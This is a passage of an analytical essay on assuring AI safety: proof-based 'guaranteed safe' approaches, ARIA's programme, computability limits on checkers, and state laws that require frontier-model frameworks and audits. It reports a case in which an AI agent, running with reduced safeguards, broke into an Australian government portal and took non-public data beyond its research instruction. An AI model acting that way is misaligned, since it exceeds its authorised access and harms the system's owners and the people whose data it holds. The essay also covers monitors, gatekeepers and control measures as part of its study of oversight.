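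Tegmark and Omohundro had set out a more ambitious version in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, every part of a system, down to its sensors and chips, would come with a proof that it meets its specification. The proofs would cover hardware because attackers have broken verified software by physically interfering with the hardware it runs on. A chip might, for example, provably erase its secret keys when someone tampers with it. The most ambitious world models would be simplified descriptions of a system, each with a proof that the description is consistent with the laws of physics. Such proofs could be enormous, but an AI could search for them and a checker of a few hundred lines of code could verify them.

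### The ARIA programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has backed this approach with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

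The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains why ARIA abandoned an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for the scheme. General models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, so many of the abilities the money was meant to buy would probably arrive anyway. ARIA later also cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems. A gatekeeper offers little protection against someone who can run a similar model without one, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an overview from mid-2026, states that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available.

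Nora Ammann now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA has moved the £18 million into open-source tools for modelling and proof, and has chosen cybersecurity as the first application. Its *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group tries to break each result. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

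Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices, and ARIA's reason for changing course was not that someone had shown modelling the physical world to be hopeless. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists an active Oxford project on certifying AI agents "in the world". But the change postpones the test that critics most wanted to see, since software security was the part of the proposal they doubted least.

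### Whether anyone can model people and biology

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This showed that the software would not fail because of bugs in its code, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

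The models needed for people and biology are much further away. Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and has to refuse harmful sequences. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and simulating them would also require accurate data about their initial state. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data from about a millionth of a human brain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

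A reader replied under Dickson's post that nobody had proposed simulating whole bodies. The reader is right about the position paper's call for DNA machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which could mean comparing each order with a list. But the same paper also describes a system that would verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a bound. That requires a model of how molecules cause disease, so Dickson did not invent the more ambitious proposal. Checking against a list requires no such model, but it would let through any dangerous sequence not on the list.

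Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection and offer three answers. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This formula is useful, but the guarantee can be weak. With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, it falls to about 37% after 10,000 steps. Somebody also has to establish ε, and there may be no data for doing so in an unfamiliar situation.

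Their second answer is that an AI can only be dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI is that dangerous, the world can be modelled accurately enough. I don't find this convincing. An attacker needs one plan that works, perhaps after several failures, while a verifier has to bound what happens under every output it approves. An AI might also predict people well using a model that nobody can read or audit.

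The third answer is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is correct, and Barwise and McCarthy said the same about verification in 1989. But it justifies writing assumptions down, not calling the result a guarantee. Dickson is wrong to suggest that supporters generally demand failure rates of zero, since their definition allows probability bounds. However, as Dickson says, a bound calculated from a doubtful model is an estimate, no matter how rigorous the calculation.

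Supporters can avoid detailed prediction by covering every possibility, as in the robot example, but critics then dispute whether the result is still useful. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the position paper's co-authors, a reader called it "risible" to claim that anyone could produce a useful model of this kind. In another comment, a reader asked how to cover every possibility in human psychology, and how much economically valuable work would be left if AI systems did only what people could verify. A person's speed has an obvious upper limit, but how a persuasive message might affect them has no comparable limit. These criticisms seem right about a chatbot that talks to the public, but too sweeping about machines whose effects are mainly physical.

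### Whether anyone can specify harm

Formal definitions of harm exist, but they depend on the choice of default and of variables. Dalrymple and colleagues cite such definitions as a starting point and acknowledge the difficulty. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether its advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dickson raises the same problem for misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when posted out of context.

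An approximate definition may also stop working once a capable system optimises for it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require specifications that a system can satisfy completely. A system that only has to keep the probability of an accident below one in a million gains nothing by optimising further, whereas one that maximises a safety score is always under pressure to exploit loopholes. The requirement reduces the pressure on a bad definition but does not correct it.

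They also suggest specifying the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian, but people can require that a car keep a certain distance from anything that might be one. When developers can't write an exact rule, they can use a stricter one that is sufficient for safety. For open-ended assistants, AI could propose specifications and find cases in which two candidates disagree, much as TiCoder does for small programs. Ammann's example of a specification limits how much more likely a harmful outcome can be than if the AI did nothing. This has the same problem as other defaults, because doing nothing is itself harmful when an AI is balancing an electricity grid.

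Dalrymple and colleagues add that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. They also see a political benefit in publishing a specification, because outsiders can then debate it. They want societies to set acceptable levels of risk through collective deliberation. That would give a specification more legitimacy, but people who agree on a risk of one in a million may still disagree about which outcomes count as bad.

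### Whether proofs can reach large networks

The ACAS Xu networks have roughly 13,000 weights each, and proving one of their properties took days. The Qwen model for which Solberg proved inferences has 32 billion weights, about 2.5 million times as many. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove a stronger property, that slightly different inputs always lead to similar scores. Proving this requires two copies of the network, because it compares two runs, and they succeeded only on small networks.

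Proofs may become shorter if people first understand how a network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this idea on tiny versions of the type of network behind language models, trained to pick the largest of K numbers. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, so a computer can establish a network's accuracy by trying them all. For larger tasks, trying every input quickly becomes impossible.

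Gross and colleagues therefore worked out what the weights were doing and used this to build 102 shorter proof strategies, which they tested on networks from 151 random starting points and for four values of K. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. The shorter proofs generally guaranteed less, but a more faithful account of how the network works improved the guarantee. The main obstacle was small, patternless errors in the weights. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. The errors accumulate as a network gets larger, so the results support the idea but don't suggest that it will soon work for a chatbot. Accuracy is also a much simpler property than safety.

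In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described replacing a neural network with a program proven correct. An automated method extracted the algorithm that a network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as a Python program, and proved in Dafny that it adds any two numbers correctly. Tegmark called this a toy example, though he also argued that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without numerical safety bounds. Addition has a short algorithm, but there may be no comparably short program for what a language model has learned about people and the world.

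Another way to avoid a long proof is to have an AI find a *certificate*, a small mathematical object that is hard to discover but easier to check. ARIA is funding work on these. Suppose a neural network controls a room's heating, and x is the difference in degrees from the desired temperature. Each minute the network at least halves the difference, and the weather adds at most 1 degree. The certificate is the range from −2 to 2:

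> If |x| ≤ 2 now, then a minute later |x| ≤ 2/2 + 1 = 2.

The room therefore stays within 2 degrees forever, and the verifier only has to confirm what the network does within that range, which is the kind of property Reluplex checks. The method suits controllers with a few measured inputs, but nobody knows what the corresponding range would be for an agent that writes emails.

Dalrymple and colleagues can also reply that size doesn't matter if the verifier checks only the network's outputs. This works when the output is something like a flight plan or software. When the output is advice to a person, checking it again raises the problem of modelling people.

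### What no checker can decide

Some critics argue that safety proofs are impossible in principle. The theorem behind most of these arguments dates from the early 1950s and concerns *non-trivial* properties, which some programs have and others lack:

> **Rice's theorem:** For any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

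What a program computes is its output for each input. "Never outputs the word *attack*" is a property of what a program computes, but "has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not, because it describes how the program is written.

To prove the theorem, suppose that a perfect checker existed for some property. Assume that a program that runs forever without output lacks the property (otherwise, use the opposite property). Let G be a program that has the property. For any program Q, build a program R that runs Q, ignores the result, and then does what G would do. If Q stops, R behaves like G and has the property. Otherwise, R runs forever without output and lacks it. Checking R would therefore show whether Q stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every Q. Nayebi's result that no method can decide corrigibility for every agent uses the same kind of construction.

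The theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is right about every program, but not one that sometimes answers "not proved". Such a checker will reject some safe programs, but a developer can design a program so that the checker can prove it safe, as with the email agent and its monitor. Compilers already reject some harmless programs because they cannot prove them harmless. The theorem is a greater problem for someone who trains a network for other purposes and only afterwards asks whether it is safe, because nobody designed that network so that its safety could be proved.

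Rice's theorem also does not apply to a single trained network with inputs of limited length, because a computer could in principle try every input. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, so the practical limit is the difficulty of the calculation. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of networks like those in ACAS Xu is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method is fast in every such case, but Reluplex was fast enough in many.

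In a November 2026 paper arguing that alignment is not solvable, Großmann collects newer results of both types. Agarwal (2026) shows that deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems for simple networks, and that the question is undecidable for systems that can run arbitrary programs. A finite number of observations generally cannot certify such a property either if the possible inputs are unlimited. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) show that no monitor can decide, for every sufficiently general system, whether an action will cause harm.

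Defenders of proofs can accept all of these results. Agarwal's point about observations supports their case against relying on tests. A monitor can avoid the result of Alfonseca and colleagues by blocking every action that it cannot prove harmless, though it would also block many harmless ones. Großmann agrees that these are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

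The theorems alone do not establish Großmann's broader conclusion that general guarantees across open-ended use are infeasible. They rule out a general method for judging systems, but not building a particular system together with its proof. Großmann's better argument against Guaranteed Safe AI is that its guarantees depend on the specification and the world model, and that an accurate world model is a strong assumption in a changing environment. Dalrymple and colleagues include this dependence in their definition, so the disagreement is over how often people can build a good enough model, which theorems about computation will not settle.

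Großmann also argues that near-perfect alignment may not be enough. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. A probability bound therefore has to cover the whole deployment, not just one conversation.

### Proofs that the critics accept

The two sides agree most about software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified programs, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Dickson accepts that verification can rule out bugs in code. One comment under the reply to critics dismisses most of the programme as premature but makes an exception for securing software.

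Several of the near-term tasks that Dalrymple and colleagues propose are of this kind. One is to translate a program from C into Rust and prove that the new program behaves the same and lacks certain types of vulnerability. Another is to build a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. In 2025 Dalrymple's favoured first demonstration was a verified firewall for the connections between parts of a power grid or water system. Ammann cites an earlier American defence programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter built to carry a crew.

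Researchers agree less when the property depends on a physical device. Dalrymple and colleagues also list AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted region, after a fixed time or on a remote command. A proof can show that a chip's logic prevents it from running without a valid signal. Proving that nobody can forge the chip's location or cut it open to bypass the logic requires a model of everything an attacker could do to the chip, and Dickson doubts that such models can support more than estimates. The logic is still worth proving, because an attacker is then limited to physical attacks.

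## Legal audits of AI developers

Lawmakers have so far required AI developers to produce documents rather than proofs. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire an independent auditor every year. Certifying a computation involves comparing it with a written text. Such an audit does the same with a company's conduct, and the company writes much of the text itself.

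### Three laws on the same pattern

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat much of its wording. All three concern *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

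Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it manages *catastrophic risk*. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

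| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

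A framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights. None of the statutes sets the danger thresholds itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), its July 2025 analysis of a draft of the California bill, that the draft "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". The committee proposed yearly audits of developers against their own plans, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them.

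New York requires slightly more than California and Illinois. A developer's framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while the other two states require only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to make rules under the act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may be able to specify some of what the statute leaves open.

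### What the Illinois auditor signs

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Illinois act. Some of the section's requirements are the same for every developer it covers. For example, a developer must review its framework every year, publish a report with each new model and make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The section also requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor checks that too.

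The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results. In short, the signature supports this claim:

> The developer substantially complied with the section, including with the framework that it wrote.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that completes at least 80% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill. A new model completes 79%, and the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. The auditor can confirm that the test took place, that the score was 79% and that the developer kept its promise. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether 80% was a sensible threshold.

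Auditing a developer against its own framework closely resembles proving that a program meets a specification written by its own programmer. In Maurer's terms, the auditor checks program correctness but not specification correctness. The developer's incentives may be even worse than the programmer's. Breaking its own framework can cost it $1 million, so vague promises are safer than precise ones. The developer may also change an inconvenient promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore fit the framework to its conduct, as Smith saw programmers do, although here the public can read the justification.

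A proof checker can't reject a specification for being careless, but other people can reject the standard used in a legal audit of an AI developer. The Illinois attorney general can sue a developer whose framework leaves out a required topic. The California and Illinois laws also leave duties under other laws in place. The Illinois act gives injured people no new right to sue, but they could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and a court might decide that a developer that kept every promise had been careless to promise so little.

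An auditor can also use judgement, which is needed to apply words such as "substantially" and "material". An auditor who finds a passage of the framework too vague to control anything could say so in the assessment of internal controls.

In other respects an auditor is a weaker check than a proof checker. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither can have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can restrict note-taking and copying. Outsiders can't repeat the check, because they see only a redacted report. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain some full reports anyway,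 since the act exempts any in their possession from public-records requests.

*The Frontier Act*, a bill in Congress published by Rep. Trahan's office, would have licensed verifiers assess the "adequacy" of a very large developer's framework for keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the same office, adds that a federal official would set minimum requirements for frameworks. That comes much closer to certifying intent, but someone would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

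### Why the law does not try to list everything

Legal texts have always had specification gaps, and lawyers have ways of dealing with them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function that trains an AI system with a contract. A contract is *incomplete* if it does not specify the intended behaviour in every contingency. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be, because nobody can foresee every case and negotiating over unlikely ones is not worth the effort.

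Incomplete contracts still work because laws, courts and shared norms fill the gaps. Suppose a hospital pays a courier to deliver blood samples by noon, and the courier meets the deadline by driving across a school playground. The contract does not mention playgrounds, but nobody would think the hospital had agreed to this. Traffic law forbids it, courts read unwritten terms into contracts, and most couriers would know better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can use such laws and norms to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do. A formal proof relies only on its specification, so it permits whatever the specification fails to exclude, as with the sorting routine that returned nothing.

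Lawmakers also choose how much to settle in advance. The standard account is *Rules versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar. A *rule* fixes what is allowed before anyone acts, such as a limit of 55 miles per hour. A *standard*, such as a ban on excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what was excessive. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so the better choice depends largely on how often similar cases arise. In a simplified version, let R be the extra cost of writing the rule, and let s and r be the costs of deciding one case under the standard and under the rule. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases n satisfies

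> n > R / (s − r).

If a rule takes $1 million of research to write and saves $10,000 per case, it pays for itself after 100 cases. This favours writing rules for things agents do constantly, such as issuing refunds, and using standards for unusual accidents that may never recur.

The three state laws mix rules and standards. The 10²⁶ threshold is a rule, while the exemption for a false statement made in good faith that "was reasonable under the circumstances" is a standard. Even the 72-hour deadline includes a standard, because it can start running when the developer has grounds for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

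Nobody can prove in advance that a system meets a standard such as reasonable care, because what the standard requires in a given case is not settled until a court decides. This flexibility lets courts deal with conduct that no drafter anticipated. But courts usually act after the harm, and damages are little use if the harm is enormous or the company cannot pay. The case for fixing rules in advance is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks, yet these laws let developers set the most important thresholds themselves.

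### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

- On 19 June an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending on instruction. It failed to get non-public data from one agency, then turned to the portal of another, Services Australia. It hacked in and retrieved public and non-public data.
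- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later.
- On 15 September Services Australia confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI for the delay before his office learned of the breach. OpenAI was responsible for most of that delay, since 83 days passed between the breach and the email, and its team had documented nothing for the first 54. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

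Only California's law was in force at the time, but the breach would probably not have been reportable under any of the three laws. All three define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same words, as one involving death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The published account describes none of these. An auditor could therefore have found OpenAI compliant with the reporting rules while the Australian government did not know about the breach.

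The missing duty is easy to write down:

> A developer that discovers that its agent has entered someone else's computer system without permission must tell the owner within 72 hours.

This would have brought the warning forward from 10 September to 15 August at the latest, counting from 12 August. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the count starts only when the developer discovers the breach.

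### What an attested record would settle

Suppose the agent had run on secure hardware that signed a record of every action. A complete record would answer most of the factual questions:

| Question | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|
| Which system was it? | Hashes of the model's weights and the agent's software |
| What did it do? | Every command it sent and every file it received |
| When? | The time of each action, if the clock was right |
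| On whose instruction? | The request to research medical spending, signed with the requester's key |

OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had "found no evidence" that the agent accessed patient-level records, and offered to provide supporting evidence. With a complete log, Services Australia could have checked for itself whether the agent had received any such files. The check relies on the first of Rhodes and Kang's assumptions, that the log recorded every action.

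A court could probably use such a record. Rule 902 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate records, so a party doesn't have to call a witness just to show that a record is genuine. The other side can still dispute what the record means.

The record would supply facts, but deciding whether anyone had done wrong would require applying a standard to them. The instruction to research medical spending did not call for a break-in and, as far as the published account shows, did not prohibit one. The portal carried out the agent's commands without asking for a password, so a court might have to decide whether the access was unlawful and, if so, who is responsible for an act that no person chose. It might also have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care when it gave an agent with fewer safeguards access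 to the live internet, and whether Services Australia took reasonable care of its portal. These decisions would affect who pays for the investigation and repairs.

A monitor that blocked or flagged unexpected commands to outside servers would have helped more than a better record, which would not have alerted anyone to the breach. OpenAI evidently already had some record of the run, since its review found the breach.

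### Which methods regulators could use now

None of the three laws requires attestation or cryptographic proofs. Illinois asks auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which would allow such methods once they are ready.

Proving which version of a model is running, and so whether it is the tested one, may be the most useful check for an auditor and the closest to ready. *AViD Workshop 2026*, which summarises a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that this looks feasible with current methods. But secure hardware is typically not yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes, and proofs of inference remain slow. A third option is to rerun a sample of a model's work and compare the outputs. Researchers have built a prototype that does this.

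For agreements between hostile states, the workshop summary describes measurements taken from outside, such as a data centre's power consumption, as more trustworthy. These show only roughly what the chips are doing, but they don't rely solely on hardware that the other side controls. The summary concludes that many of the methods are not yet ready for use at scale.

Ansari calls 15 of 20 methods "currently deployable", which sounds more optimistic, but the label does not mean that they are good enough for a regulator. The ratings assume a cooperative company and users of at most medium capability. A second rater scored seven of the methods, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

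Ansari also criticises the state laws for basing coverage on the computing power used in training a model. Developers can now make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or giving it better tools. A model trained with just under the threshold of 10²⁶ operations could therefore become as capable as one above it, but the state would not require its developer to produce a framework for an auditor to check.
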